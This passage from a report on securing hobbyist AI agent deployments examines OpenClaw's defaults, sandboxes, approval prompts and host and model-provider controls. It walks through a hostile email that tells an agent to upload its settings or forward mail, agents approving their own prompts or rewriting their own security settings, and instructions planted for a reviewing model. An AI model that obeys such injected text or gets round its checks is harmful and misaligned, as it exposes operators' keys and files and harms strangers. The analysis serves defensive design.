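Developers of MCP servers appeal by opening a public issue on GitHub, where they name the server and explain why it should stay. Anyone can then see how the maintainers handle complaints, but the developer has to discuss an accusation of malware in public. ClawHub could offer some of this openness without exposing individual developers by publishing how many appeals it receives, how long they take and how many succeed.

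## Safety defaults in agent frameworks

Registry scanners miss some malicious skills, and they don't check the emails and web pages that an agent reads. The agent framework runs the agent's commands and holds its keys, so it largely determines how much harm a malicious skill or email can do. A hobbyist who keeps the default settings gets whatever limits the framework's developers chose.

### What OpenClaw does with no configuration

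OpenClaw's *Security* says the software "ships with conservative defaults". The Gateway, OpenClaw's long-running core program, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and the operator must set up working authentication before opening it to other computers. When a stranger writes to the agent, most chat channels reply with a pairing code and ignore the message until the operator approves the sender. In group chats, the agent responds only if the group is on an approved list, and usually only when someone mentions it.

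OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* says, "Sandboxing is off by default." Without a sandbox to isolate them, the agent's commands run directly on the operator's computer, and OpenClaw does not ask for approval first. These commands can read the operator's documents and photos, delete files and contact any website. An agent with the messaging tool can also send messages across the operator's conversations and apps.

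Both descriptions are accurate because the cautious settings control who may give the agent orders, while the permissive ones control what the agent may do. Pairing keeps a stranger from telling the agent to delete a folder, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting the folder on its own.

Container images are an exception to the cautious settings. A container packages a program with everything it needs and isolates it from the rest of the computer. A program that listens only inside its container can't be reached from outside, so OpenClaw's images listen for outside connections by default, and the documentation tells operators to use authentication with these images. Someone who chooses a container for safety therefore has to take more care with network access.

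The OpenClaw 2.0 installer now stops before changing anything if a network installation would expose OpenClaw without authentication, according to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026). Version 2.0 also added a local store for passwords and keys, and a sandbox for untrusted code. The store isn't encrypted and the sandbox is off by default, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (ClawBeat, 2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register.

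### One trusted operator per installation

OpenClaw's developers assume that each installation serves one person, who owns the machine and has chosen to give the agent access to it. This person would gain little from confirming every command they had just asked for. An earlier, longer version of OpenClaw's *Security* calls running commands without prompts "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". Later documentation extends the assumption of a single user to teams whose members trust each other.

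The same guide tells operators to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act. Finally, it tells them to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage this could do. OpenClaw's defaults do a good job of controlling who can talk to the agent, but they leave most of the work of limiting damage to the operator.

The trust model also determines what the project counts as a flaw. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that between 10 January and 30 April 2026 the project received 1,309 security reports, published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it closed 95. People install the agent to run commands, and his examples of invalid reports include the complaint that "the agent runs commands".

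OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack gets around a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. A default installation has no sandbox and no approval rule for commands. An email that caused the agent to hand over the operator's files might therefore not count as a vulnerability.

Assuming a single trusted operator leaves an agent exposed to prompt injection. When the operator asks the agent to read the inbox, it can find an attacker's instructions in an email. OpenClaw's guide acknowledges that this can happen even if only the operator can message the agent. Pairing can't solve the problem, because people use an inbox partly to hear from strangers.

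Steinberger's post also criticises *Agents of Chaos*, a paper for which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, allowed broad shell access and used no sandbox, then wrote as if users got this "out of the box". His objection about the guardrails is fair, but new operators today do get broad shell access and no sandbox. The defaults may have been stricter during the study, since an older copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* says that running without approval is "now the default host behavior".

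### One hostile email, three configurations

Suppose an attacker sends the home assistant's operator an email that looks like a delivery notice but contains instructions for the agent to run a command that uploads OpenClaw's settings folder to the attacker's server. The agent reads the email at 3 a.m., during one of its half-hourly checks.

With the default settings, the model is the main defence. OpenClaw marks outside text as untrusted. It also removes special symbols that could make part of the email look like a message from the operator or the system, as OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains. A strong model may well ignore the attacker's request. If it obeys, the command runs immediately, without an approval request to the sleeping operator, and the attacker gets the agent's keys.

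**With approval prompts**, OpenClaw compares the command with a list of permitted ones. The upload isn't on the list, so OpenClaw sends the operator an approval request. If nobody answers in time, it blocks the upload by default, and the attack fails. During the day, a busy operator might tap "allow".

OpenClaw has blocked several ways to bypass these prompts. It ties each approval to the exact command and folder and, where it can, to the contents of the script the command would run. If the script changes before it starts, OpenClaw refuses to run it. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's mouse and keyboard control while a request is waiting, so the agent can't just click to approve its own request. According to OpenClaw's current *Exec approvals*, these Mac protections do not cover browser automation or other companies' automation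 software.

**With a sandbox and a network allowlist**, the command runs in a container that doesn't include the settings folder. OpenClaw doesn't let a sandbox access folders that hold credentials, even if the operator relaxes its other rules. The container also can't reach the attacker's server, because its address isn't on the allowlist. The attack fails even if the model follows the attacker's instructions and the operator would have approved the command.

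A cleverer attacker might avoid commands altogether and send an email telling the agent to forward the last ten messages to an "accounts department". Command approvals may not apply if the agent sends mail through a plugin. A network allowlist, which controls the services the agent can contact, would not help either. It has to include the agent's mail service, and the attacker can have an account on the same service. To stop this attack, the framework would have to check the recipient.

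The location of the filter matters too. OpenClaw's sandbox normally contains only the agent's tools, while the Gateway stays outside with an ordinary internet connection. One operator therefore decided against the built-in sandbox and put a firewall around the virtual machine that runs all of OpenClaw (*Sandbox vs Network Isolation*). Docker, which makes container software, describes a setup that also runs all of OpenClaw in a sandbox, behind a network filter.

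Proxyline, OpenClaw's own component, sends the framework's traffic through a filter chosen by the operator. OpenClaw added it because a web address can point to a harmless machine when it is checked and to a private one a moment later. However, OpenClaw acknowledges that other programs the agent starts can bypass Proxyline. The upload command in the first email could be one of them.

### How other frameworks set their limits

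NVIDIA's NemoClaw gives OpenClaw stricter defaults. It runs the assistant with OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software, and applies a policy file that sets rules for file and network access when it creates the sandbox. If the agent tries to reach a site that isn't listed, OpenShell holds the request and prompts the operator to approve it. Approval lasts only for that session. To make a permanent change, the operator has to edit the policy file and run setup again.

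NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes restricted, balanced and open versions of these rules. Balanced is the default and adds several software catalogues and a search service. NVIDIA's list of default destinations also includes GitHub and Telegram, although the same page lists Telegram as an addition in the open version. Either way, a hobbyist who talks to the agent through Telegram has to allow that connection.

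Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks each action against written rules before the agent carries it out. Microsoft reports that the check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond in 99% of cases, so speed is no reason to leave it off. The toolkit also has resource limits and an emergency stop. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* argues for building such checks into the software because "Optional security tends to go unadopted." Yet the toolkit is a separate package, which developers have to find, install and connect to their framework.

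SecureClaw, an add-on for OpenClaw, runs 55 automated checks, according to SecurityWeek. But the hobbyists most likely to install it are already worried about security.

Hermes Agent, a framework from Nous Research, can run commands, file operations and Python code in a separate environment while its main process handles requests for other tools. According to OpenClaw's comparison of the two designs, what such code can reach still depends on the tools, folders and network rules the operator sets up. Running the work elsewhere protects the home computer, but a key copied into the separate environment is still exposed there.

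The following table compares OpenClaw's defaults with stricter choices.

| Area | OpenClaw's default | A stricter setting in OpenClaw | An example from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Commands can use the operator's files | A sandbox with a read-only workspace | NemoClaw applies file rules when it creates the sandbox |
| Network | The Gateway accepts only local connections, but commands can contact any site | No network in the sandbox | NemoClaw asks about unlisted sites |
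| Credentials | A local store without encryption | Temporary cloud workers receive credentials that expire after ten minutes | In Hermes, exposure depends on the chosen setup |
| Approvals | None for commands | Ask about every command that isn't on a list | Claude Code has a model check actions on most plans |
| Spending | No limit, even in the "hardened" example settings | An operator can set one with the model provider, if it offers one | Microsoft's toolkit can limit computing resources |
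| Logs | Transcripts stay on the operator's disk | Extra monitoring through standard logging tools | Cambridge's sandbox guidance uses a log of blocked connections |

The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* advises developers to start with all outside connections blocked. When a job fails, they look in the log to see which site it needed and allow that site by hand. The university calls the arrangement experimental. This setup would suit a programmer at a desk better than a hobbyist whose agent works overnight.

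### Why a denylist goes out of date

A denylist permits an agent to do anything that isn't on the list, while an allowlist permits only what is on it. The difference matters most when the software changes, because new features are automatically permitted under a denylist but not under an allowlist.

An agent running on OpenClaw can use a tool to change some of OpenClaw's configuration, such as how the agent responds in a group chat. The developers kept a list of sensitive settings that the agent could not change. The list was flawed because they had to update it by hand and did not add every new sensitive setting as they added features.

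Suppose OpenClaw had 100 settings and the denylist covered all 20 dangerous ones. If the developers then added 30 settings, five of them dangerous, and forgot to update the denylist, the agent could change those five. With an allowlist of ten harmless settings, the agent could still change only those ten. Forgetting to update the allowlist would, at worst, leave harmless new settings locked.

A flaw in OpenClaw could have let an agent under an attacker's influence change settings for running commands, forwarding credentials and routing network traffic. The changes could survive a restart, so one hostile web page could have weakened the agent permanently. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity because OpenClaw's security model does not treat the model as trusted. Version 2026.4.23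 replaced the guard's denylist with a short allowlist.

The default for commands can undermine the settings allowlist. The settings file is on the operator's computer, and an unsandboxed agent can run commands there without approval. It should therefore be able to edit the file directly, without using the guarded tool. OpenClaw's *Trust model* says to treat anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator. So the allowlist protects the settings properly only if the operator has also restricted the agent's commands.

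Another flaw of the same kind let files in a project folder set special variables that changed how OpenClaw behaved. Snyk, a security company, classified the cause as an "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs".

Allowlists also fail if they use unreliable identifiers. According to GitLab, one of OpenClaw's checks on Telegram senders accepted usernames instead of permanent account numbers. A stranger who claimed a username that an approved person had given up could have passed the check.

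Commands are even harder to identify. An operator might allow Python so that the agent can run one script, without realising that Python can run any other code as well. OpenClaw lets the operator limit the permission to a particular script. It can also ask before running code typed directly into a command, but this setting is off by default. OpenClaw also checks inside some commands that contain others, so that a permitted command cannot hide a forbidden one.

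### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, OpenClaw reported the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, one of the OpenClaw Foundation's main donors. The programme uses AI models to search open-source software for flaws, and engineers check what they find. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week and produced 64 proposed fixes.

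ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account, reports that auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. They rated two as high severity, 16 as medium, six as low and none as critical. According to the summary, OpenClaw released fixes in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 for all the findings that needed action.

Several causes recurred. OpenClaw did not always apply a person's permissions at every step of a request, so someone with limited rights might have been able to get an agent to do something they could not do directly. It sometimes had several internal names for one thing, and a rule that recognised only one could miss the others. In other cases, it checked one file or action and then used a different one. Access could also continue after an operator withdrew it if the agent was in the middle of a long task.

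Some of these flaws matter more for a shared agent than for a hobbyist's, because an agent that only its owner may use has fewer permissions to mix up. Steinberger made a similar point about the project's earlier repairs, most of which addressed threats from multiple users that "most users never hit". But a single operator can also be harmed if the framework runs something different from what it checked.

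OpenClaw's rules let the default agent run commands without approval, so an audit that looks for places where software breaks its own rules would not catch this. *OpenClaw is Cooked*, by flyingpenguin, criticizes the defaults more harshly. It counts 433 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in five months and argues that OpenClaw repaired individual flaws while leaving its poor defaults alone. The number is hard to interpret because a famous project attracts more people looking for flaws.

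The pace of OpenClaw's development is a better reason for stricter defaults. In *How I Accidentally Ended Up Helping Secure OpenClaw*, Jesse (2026), a full-time security maintainer on loan from the software company Atlassian, writes that AI generated almost all of the project's code, and that in May its 15 to 20 core maintainers could add changes directly to the main version. With so much new code, some flaws will get through, and a sandbox could limit what an attacker gains from them.

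### Whether people keep protective settings

OpenClaw could turn on approval prompts for everyone, but people might turn them off or approve everything. Jesse, who wrote OpenClaw's security roadmap, says prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them. He also says, without giving figures, that after a few minutes users switch to "YOLO mode", which runs every command without asking.

By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command and every file change. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised a post by Anthropic's engineers and called the prompts "security theater".

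A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading an agent's requests. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of them. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to plant harmful requests and track how often people refused them, and whether that rate fell as the day went on.

There is better evidence that permission prompts led some people to bypass them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that some developers skipped permission checks altogether, despite the word "dangerously" in the option's name, because they could not otherwise start a long task and walk away.

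Anthropic responded by having a model check each action instead, and later made this the default on most plans. The checker is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The user gets fewer prompts but depends on one model to catch another's mistakes.

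OpenClaw offers a similar "auto" mode, but only as an option. It runs commands on the allowlist immediately and sends any other command to a reviewing model, along with the command's folder and some technical details. The original version could approve a single low-risk command and passed anything doubtful to the operator. The current version can also approve medium-risk commands, or refuse a command outright and give the agent a reason.

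The reviewer can be a stronger model than the agent's own, which would help a hobbyist who runs a small model at home. But OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* does not list the operator's original request among the information the reviewer receives. The reviewer can classify deleting a folder as risky, but may be unable to check whether the operator asked for it. An attacker could also put instructions for the reviewer in a command. OpenClaw tells the reviewer to treat the command as untrusted and sends such cases to a person.

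Operators can also escape restrictions by modifying their own copy of the code. But GitHub's fork count doesn't show how many forks removed a protection, because people also fork code to propose improvements or keep a copy. An operator who dislikes prompts can turn on YOLO mode with one command, without needing a fork.

Neglect may be a bigger problem with forks than deliberate changes. A fork made before version 2026.4.23 keeps the faulty denylist until its owner applies the fix. The owner may never learn of the flaw, and so may run a less secure agent without intending to.

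OpenClaw cannot reliably measure how many operators change their security settings, because its statistics on feature use are opt-in. Few people adopted two-factor login on npm until it became mandatory, which suggests that most operators will not turn on a sandbox by themselves. The npm case is weaker evidence of how many would turn one off if it got in their way.

### The case for convenience

People install an agent so that it can do things on their computer. Jesse argues that removing those abilities for security would leave nobody with a reason to run OpenClaw. Locking down an assistant so that it can't open the folder its owner needs doesn't improve safety if the owner replaces it with one that has no protections.

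Steinberger says OpenClaw tightened its security rules and accepted that some features would stop working, even where they had been fine for one person with one computer. Individual users lost those features to protections that mainly benefited companies.

The developers also defend the owner's right to decide. According to its security roadmap, OpenClaw should not "pretend users do not own their own machines". A person may reasonably give an agent full control of a spare computer that holds nothing valuable. Only the owner knows what is on the machine, and a rule written for everyone will be too strict for some owners.

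This is a strong argument against a mandate but a weaker one against a safety default, which the owner can still change. In its statement of aims, OpenClaw opposes "convenience wrappers that hide critical security decisions" (OpenClaw). Its setup asks the operator to acknowledge the risk, but the quick route then gives the agent full access. A beginner who accepts a general warning has not necessarily decided to let the agent read every file.

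Owners also have less right to decide what an agent does when it could harm other people. An owner has accepted, at least in theory, the risk that the agent will delete their photos, but the strangers it emails haven't agreed to any risk. A framework therefore has a better case for restricting messages to new people than for restricting what the agent does with its owner's files.

### A minimum set of defaults

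The following defaults would deal with both versions of the hostile email. Each would also stop some agents from doing useful work.

| Default | What it would prevent or limit | What it would break |
|---|---|---|
| Run commands in a sandbox that contains only the agent's workspace | Theft or deletion of the operator's other files | Jobs that use other folders or programs, and easy setup on computers without container software |
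| Allow connections only to listed sites | Uploads to an attacker's server | Open-ended web research and overnight jobs that need a new site |
| Keep account keys outside the sandbox | Theft of keys by a bad skill or command | Command-line programs that need their own key |
| Ask before messaging a new recipient, spending money, installing software or leaving the sandbox | Harm to strangers and lasting changes to the computer | Automatic replies to new people, and jobs that need an answer while the operator is away |
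| Stop the agent from changing its own security settings | An attack that weakens the agent permanently | Asking the agent to reconfigure its own protections |
| Set a daily spending limit during installation | Large bills from an agent stuck in a loop | Long jobs that reach the limit before they finish |
| Keep a log that the agent cannot edit | An agent or attacker hiding what happened | Completely private sessions |

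OpenClaw already has much of the software needed for safer defaults. According to its *Docker backend*, once an operator turns on the standard sandbox, the container has no network connection, cannot change its own system files and runs without administrator rights. The project would mainly need to turn this sandbox on in new installations. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the result as "not a perfect security boundary", but says it limits the damage "when the model does something dumb".

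Network access would cause the most trouble. An agent in a sandbox with no connection can't use GitHub, for example. One hobbyist's guide, *Docker Sandbox*, gets around this with two containers. Ordinary work runs in one without a network, and commands that start with "gh", GitHub's command-line program, run in another with a connection and a GitHub key. Few beginners could build this themselves, so a framework would have to supply similar setups for common services.

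Web browsing needs a different exception because nobody can list every useful site in advance. OpenClaw gives its sandboxed browser a separate network, since the browser cannot work without one. A framework could also have a second agent, with no access to the operator's files, accounts or command line, read the web and pass a summary to the main agent. OpenClaw already recommends such a "reader agent". This would prevent a hostile page from using the reader agent to steal the operator's files or account data, though the page could still influence the summary.

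The approval rule should cover few enough actions that people keep reading the requests. An assistant that writes to the operator's family every day would ask for approval only once for each relative. One that tried to email 200 strangers would produce 200 requests, or a single request that showed the number. If nobody answered, the framework would refuse the action and leave a message saying so. The operator then wouldn't have to guess why the job had failed, as some npm 12 users do when npm skips an install script.

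OpenClaw could apply these defaults to new installations first and offer them to existing operators with a test run showing which of the agent's recent jobs would have failed. An operator could then allow access to a single folder or site, and would have less reason to switch to YOLO mode.

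## What hosting platforms and model providers can require

Operators can change a framework's defaults, but they can't switch off a rule that a hosting platform or model provider applies on its own machines. Either company can stop serving a customer who breaks its rules.

A host can see which account pays for a server, how much traffic the server handles, and which of its ports (numbered entry points for network connections) are open. It usually doesn't see the agent's instructions, and encryption hides the content of most connections. A model provider receives the prompts, the model's tool calls and their results, but it often can't tell which machine the agent runs on, or who operates the agent if another company resold the service.

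### How many installations strangers can reach

Security companies count OpenClaw installations by scanning public internet addresses and checking what responds. The scans mostly find rented servers, because home routers normally block incoming connections to home computers.

Censys, which scans the whole public internet, found 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. "Exposed" means that a stranger could reach the control panel, the web page from which an operator runs the agent. Most panels required a token before showing anything else, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Censys searched for panel titles containing the project's two older names, so it would have missed any panel that already carried the name OpenClaw.

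Modat, another security company, started from 1,487 machines that announced themselves over a protocol meant for local networks. It could reach the control panel on only 88 of them.

In February, SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed OpenClaw installations at 28,663 addresses and judged 63% of them vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SecurityScorecard's own article, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, gives 35.4%. The two figures may come from different days, since the company updated its data every 15 minutes, or from different definitions of "vulnerable".

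SecurityScorecard's count later reached 135,000 installations. On 31 March, a security blogger searched Censys' data and found 63,070, about half of them on the Chinese clouds Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes the difference as a fall of roughly 53% in six weeks. Some of the difference may come from how installations were counted. SecurityScorecard's first count averaged 1.4 installations per address, so at that ratio 135,000 installations would occupy about 96,000 addresses. The March search also covered only four ports, so it missed installations on other ports.

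*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a report of more than 500,000 reachable installations in the same month, eight times the blogger's figure. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI*, reports that Censys counted more than 54,000 control panels by July, and adds that the findings don't establish whether attackers could exploit them. Tens of thousands of reachable installations is a safe estimate, but nobody knows how many a stranger could take over or how many belong to hobbyists.

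A panel without working access control can expose everything the agent has. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed panels in January. The researcher read the keys to connected applications from an agent's settings file, then typed requests to the agent and gained full control of its container. Attackers are also looking for such panels. A decoy server run for the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests between 10 March and 13 April that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI tools.

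Many operators expose their agents by accident. By default, OpenClaw's control panel accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, which is inconvenient when that machine is a rented server. Operators change one setting to reach the panel remotely, but that lets everyone else reach it too. According to O'Reilly's summary of a talk by Erik Hanchett of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the fix takes two minutes, but most people never make it.

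### What one-click images turn on

Several hosts offer an image, a copy of an operating system with OpenClaw already installed. Whoever builds the image chooses the settings a beginner starts with. The builder is usually the host, but AWS also lists images from outside sellers. The image from one seller, Verified Images, turns off password logins, installs operating-system updates automatically and backs up the agent's settings every night.

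The table compares the images of three hosts.

| | DigitalOcean | Hostinger (rented server) | AWS Lightsail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Token and device pairing | Token, on a random port | Device pairing |
| Sandbox | On, with outbound connections blocked | Further hardening is the customer's job | On |
| Updates and backups | Automatic for the operating system, by hand for OpenClaw | By hand for OpenClaw | Automatic backups of the configuration |
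| Model | Customer's choice, including DigitalOcean's own service | Customer's choice | Amazon Bedrock by default |

The Hostinger entries come from the company's *How to secure and harden OpenClaw security* and its installation guide. According to the guide, customers start each update from a menu. AWS's *Amazon Lightsail now offers OpenClaw, a private self-hosted AI assistant* (2026) describes the pairing and backups, and InfoQ (2026) lists the sandbox among the image's protections.

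All three hosts lock the control panel by default, which addresses the most common mistake. DigitalOcean went furthest. Its engineers built the image in January from a stable release, because the newest code could work one minute and fail the next. They encrypted all connections to the panel, ran agents in containers so that the agents couldn't read the model key, and added software that blocks IP addresses after repeated failed requests.

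Customers then complained that the agent couldn't do anything. On its catalogue page for OpenClaw, DigitalOcean calls this the most common problem after a fresh installation and gives three commands to fix it. These send the agent's commands through the Gateway, turn off approval requests and lift the limits on what the agent can run, including the block on outbound connections. DigitalOcean describes the change as safe on a server used for nothing else, because the agent's account still can't touch system files.

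That reassurance covers the server, but not the operator's mail or the strangers the agent can now write to. It is also unclear how much of the sandbox remains, because the same page describes OpenClaw both as running inside containers and as running directly on the operating system. If the second description is right, the agent's commands run outside any container and can probably read OpenClaw's own settings folder.

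DigitalOcean has a fair reason to turn off approval requests, since nobody sits at a rented server to answer them. But its server image could send those requests to the operator's phone, and it could allow connections only to a list of common services. If the default blocked nearly everything, operators would look up how to turn it off and lose its protection.

Updates are the other weak point. In late July, DigitalOcean's page listed OpenClaw 2026.5.6, which was more than two months old, judging by its number. Customers can update it with one command, which DigitalOcean added in February, but they have to remember to do so. Censys' figures for n8n, a task-automation program that people also install on their own servers, suggest that many forget. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the median n8n server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind.

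More people update their software after news of a serious flaw. Hinton also reports Censys' figures for Cleo, a file-transfer product. About 1.9% of its servers moved to a newer version in an ordinary month, and the rate rose to 38.4% after a critical flaw was disclosed. A host that emailed its customers about urgent OpenClaw fixes might get a similar response, which would still leave most of them unprotected a month later. Installing urgent fixes automatically would reach nearly everyone but would break some agents.

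### A host's powers, one by one

A hardened image is one of seven measures open to a host. Most of them also work on customers who installed OpenClaw by hand.

| Measure | Trigger | Action | Cost to honest customers | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened image | A one-click installation | Turn on a login, a sandbox and updates | Some jobs fail at first | Change the settings |
| Closed ports | A new server starts | Block outside access to the panel | A less convenient connection | Reopen the port |
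| Outbound limits | A burst of mail or connections | Slow or block that traffic | Newsletters and large research jobs stall | Send through a webmail service |
| Spending cap | The bill reaches a set amount | Stop paid services | Long jobs stop halfway | Raise the cap |
| Abuse contact | A complaint from outside | Pass it on and ask for a reply | Time spent on mistaken complaints | Act through accounts that hide the server |
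| Suspension | Serious harm, or no reply | Disconnect the server | Lost work if the host is wrong | Move to another host |
| Identity check | A new account or a risky request | Ask for proof of identity | Less privacy, and exclusion of people without papers | Use stolen documents or a reseller |

Closing the port burdens honest customers the least. They can still reach the panel through an encrypted tunnel, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends, and an agent that exchanges messages with its operator over Telegram can fetch them without an open port. Hostinger's random port is a weaker substitute because it would hide an installation from a scan like the one in March, but not from a more thorough search.

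A host can also scan its own network for open panels without reading customers' disks. Outside groups already run similar scans for other software. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes new daily scans for 15 frameworks that let AI agents break into computers, and the foundation offers reports to subscribers. A host that learned of an unlocked OpenClaw panel could warn the customer and close the port if the customer didn't reply within a day.

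Limits on outbound traffic are hard to target precisely. A host can block the port that mail servers use, but the Bau Lab's agents sent their email through Proton Mail, whose traffic looks like any other encrypted connection. The host would notice only an unusual volume of traffic, which a cruel message to one person would not produce.

Spending caps matter little for the server, which costs a fixed fee of about $12 a month at DigitalOcean. The large bills come from using the model. OpenClaw's documentation describes a managed Hostinger plan with prepaid AI credits. An agent stuck in a loop on that plan can spend no more than the credits its owner has bought, even if the owner never sets a cap.

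An abuse contact helps only people who know which host to write to. The matplotlib maintainer, for instance, was dealing with an agent that acted through online accounts, which don't show visitors which company hosts the agent. When a complaint arrives, the host can rarely judge the content of the dispute, but it can ask the customer to respond, restrict outbound traffic while it waits, and disconnect the machine if the harm continues. Keeping the disk for some weeks after a suspension would let a wrongly accused customer recover their work.

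Identity checks are the most intrusive measure and would rarely help with an honest operator's mistake. Hosts normally have a payment record for each customer already. If they asked every hobbyist for a passport to rent a $12 server, they would collect a lot of sensitive data to deter the few who intend harm, and those few could use a home computer instead. A check makes more sense when a customer asks for something unusual, such as hundreds of servers at once or permission to send bulk mail.

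### What a model provider can refuse

A model provider can attach conditions to every API key it issues. A usage policy for agents might forbid bulk messages to strangers or require an agent to identify itself as software when it writes to someone new. The policy takes effect when the customer opens an account, and honest operators can comply with almost no effort. Because anyone can ignore the policy, it is mainly useful for giving the provider stated grounds to act later.

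The provider has to notice misuse before it can act. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes real-time monitoring from activity logs. A monitor can check each request as it arrives and then discard it. Some cloud companies already sold language models to businesses with abuse checks but no stored logs. Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools, while detecting harm that builds up over weeks requires logs.

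A provider that sees every prompt may still miss misuse. If an agent asks the model to draft 200 similar emails, the provider can't easily tell whether they are wedding invitations or a scam. An operator can also split the work between two providers so that neither sees enough to object. When a request looks doubtful, Chan and colleagues suggest pausing the activity until the user confirms it, as banks do with unusual payments. An honest operator's job paused overnight would then have to wait until the operator confirmed it in the morning.

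Suspending a key stops the agent at its next request to the model, wherever the agent is running, but a script it has already started can keep running. Suspension also cuts off the operator's other programs that use the same key. The operator may be a victim of theft, since intruders can find keys through an open control panel. In that case, suspension prevents further charges. A deliberate abuser can open another account, switch providers or use a stolen key.

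Resellers make these requirements harder to enforce. Hostinger's customers, for example, can buy credits without having an account with any model company. The model's supplier may then see only Hostinger's account, while Hostinger knows who the customer is. Cancelling that account would cut off every customer, so the supplier needs a way to identify one customer to Hostinger by a code and ask for action. Hostinger can pass on the request without revealing the customer's name.

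AWS can be both the hosting platform and the model provider for an agent on Lightsail. AWS's *Get started with OpenClaw on Lightsail* explains that a new installation comes connected to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. AWS could in principle match an agent's requests to the server that sends them. That would make abuse easier to trace, but it would also give one company an unusually full picture of somebody's life.

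#### Restrictions on other companies' frameworks

A provider can also refuse to serve agents built on a framework it didn't make. Its reason might be safety, if the framework runs commands without a sandbox or approval, but it might also be commercial. OpenClaw can use either a metered key or an existing login. A flat monthly subscription suits a person who types a few questions a day, but an agent that checks in every half hour makes about 1,440 requests in a 30-day month from check-ins alone. Providers that sell their own agents also gain if a free competitor becomes harder to use.

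The terms of a restriction usually show whether its purpose is safety or money. If a provider bars a framework from its subscriptions but allows it for anyone who pays per request, the reason is money, since the danger to the public is the same either way. That can be legitimate, but the provider shouldn't call it a safety measure. A safety rule would apply however the customer pays. It would set a condition, such as approval before an agent messages a new person, and accept any framework that met it, including a rival's.

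Such a rule would be hard to enforce. A framework can send its name and settings with each request, but operators who control the code can falsify both. Chan and colleagues note that firmly proving an agent's origin may require cryptographic methods. A provider that blocked OpenClaw by name would mostly stop people who hadn't tried to hide it, and they are the most likely to keep a safe default.

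### Visibility without a central operator

Chan and colleagues give the fullest proposal for agents that no company runs. They aim for visibility, meaning information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. Besides monitoring and logs, they propose agent identifiers, which show that an agent took an action and can link to a card listing the agent's user, its developer and the tools it can access.

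Most of the paper assumes that a company runs the agent or its model and so already sees the inputs and outputs. For users who run downloadable models or combine several companies' systems, the paper proposes relying on two other parties. Compute providers, which rent out hardware, could look for very large deployments and ask the customer to prove that identifiers or logs are in place. Providers of tools and services could refuse agents that carry no identifier. A bank, for example, might deal only with agents from certain trusted companies.

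A compute threshold meant to find large deployments would miss nearly every hobbyist. When an agent uses a commercial model, the model provider does the heavy computing, and the agent itself can run on the cheapest server. An agent that slanders someone uses no more computing power than one that runs a plant-watering schedule. The threshold would usefully catch a person running thousands of agents, but it can't detect a single harmful one.

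Having services refuse access works better for governing hobbyist agents, because even a small agent needs accounts. The paper acknowledges that an agent can get around this by using a website through a browser, as a person would. It suggests tests that tell humans from software, or proof of identity for risky actions, but warns that agents might forge or steal documents. The browser skill on ClawHub that advertised ways past CAPTCHAs shows that people are already trying to defeat tests of the first kind.

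A few companies dominate the market for rented computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. A government could misuse the records, and a careless company could leak them. If useful services accepted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use one of those companies even if it logged far too much or worked badly in their language. Hobbyists who had built their own agents to avoid such companies would lose the most.

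Chan and colleagues therefore favour starting with voluntary standards rather than calling for immediate adoption. They would concentrate on dangerous services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, and on business use before personal use. Their model for a free identifier is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues certificates for secure websites. DigitalOcean's OpenClaw image already gets its certificate from Let's Encrypt.

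Such an identifier would prove little. A Let's Encrypt certificate, like the MCP Registry's name checks, shows only that its holder controls an address. A free agent identifier would let a service recognise an agent it had seen before, but an operator with a bad record could discard it and request another. Services would have to give new identifiers fewer privileges, such as a lower limit on messages, and honest newcomers would face the same restrictions for a while.

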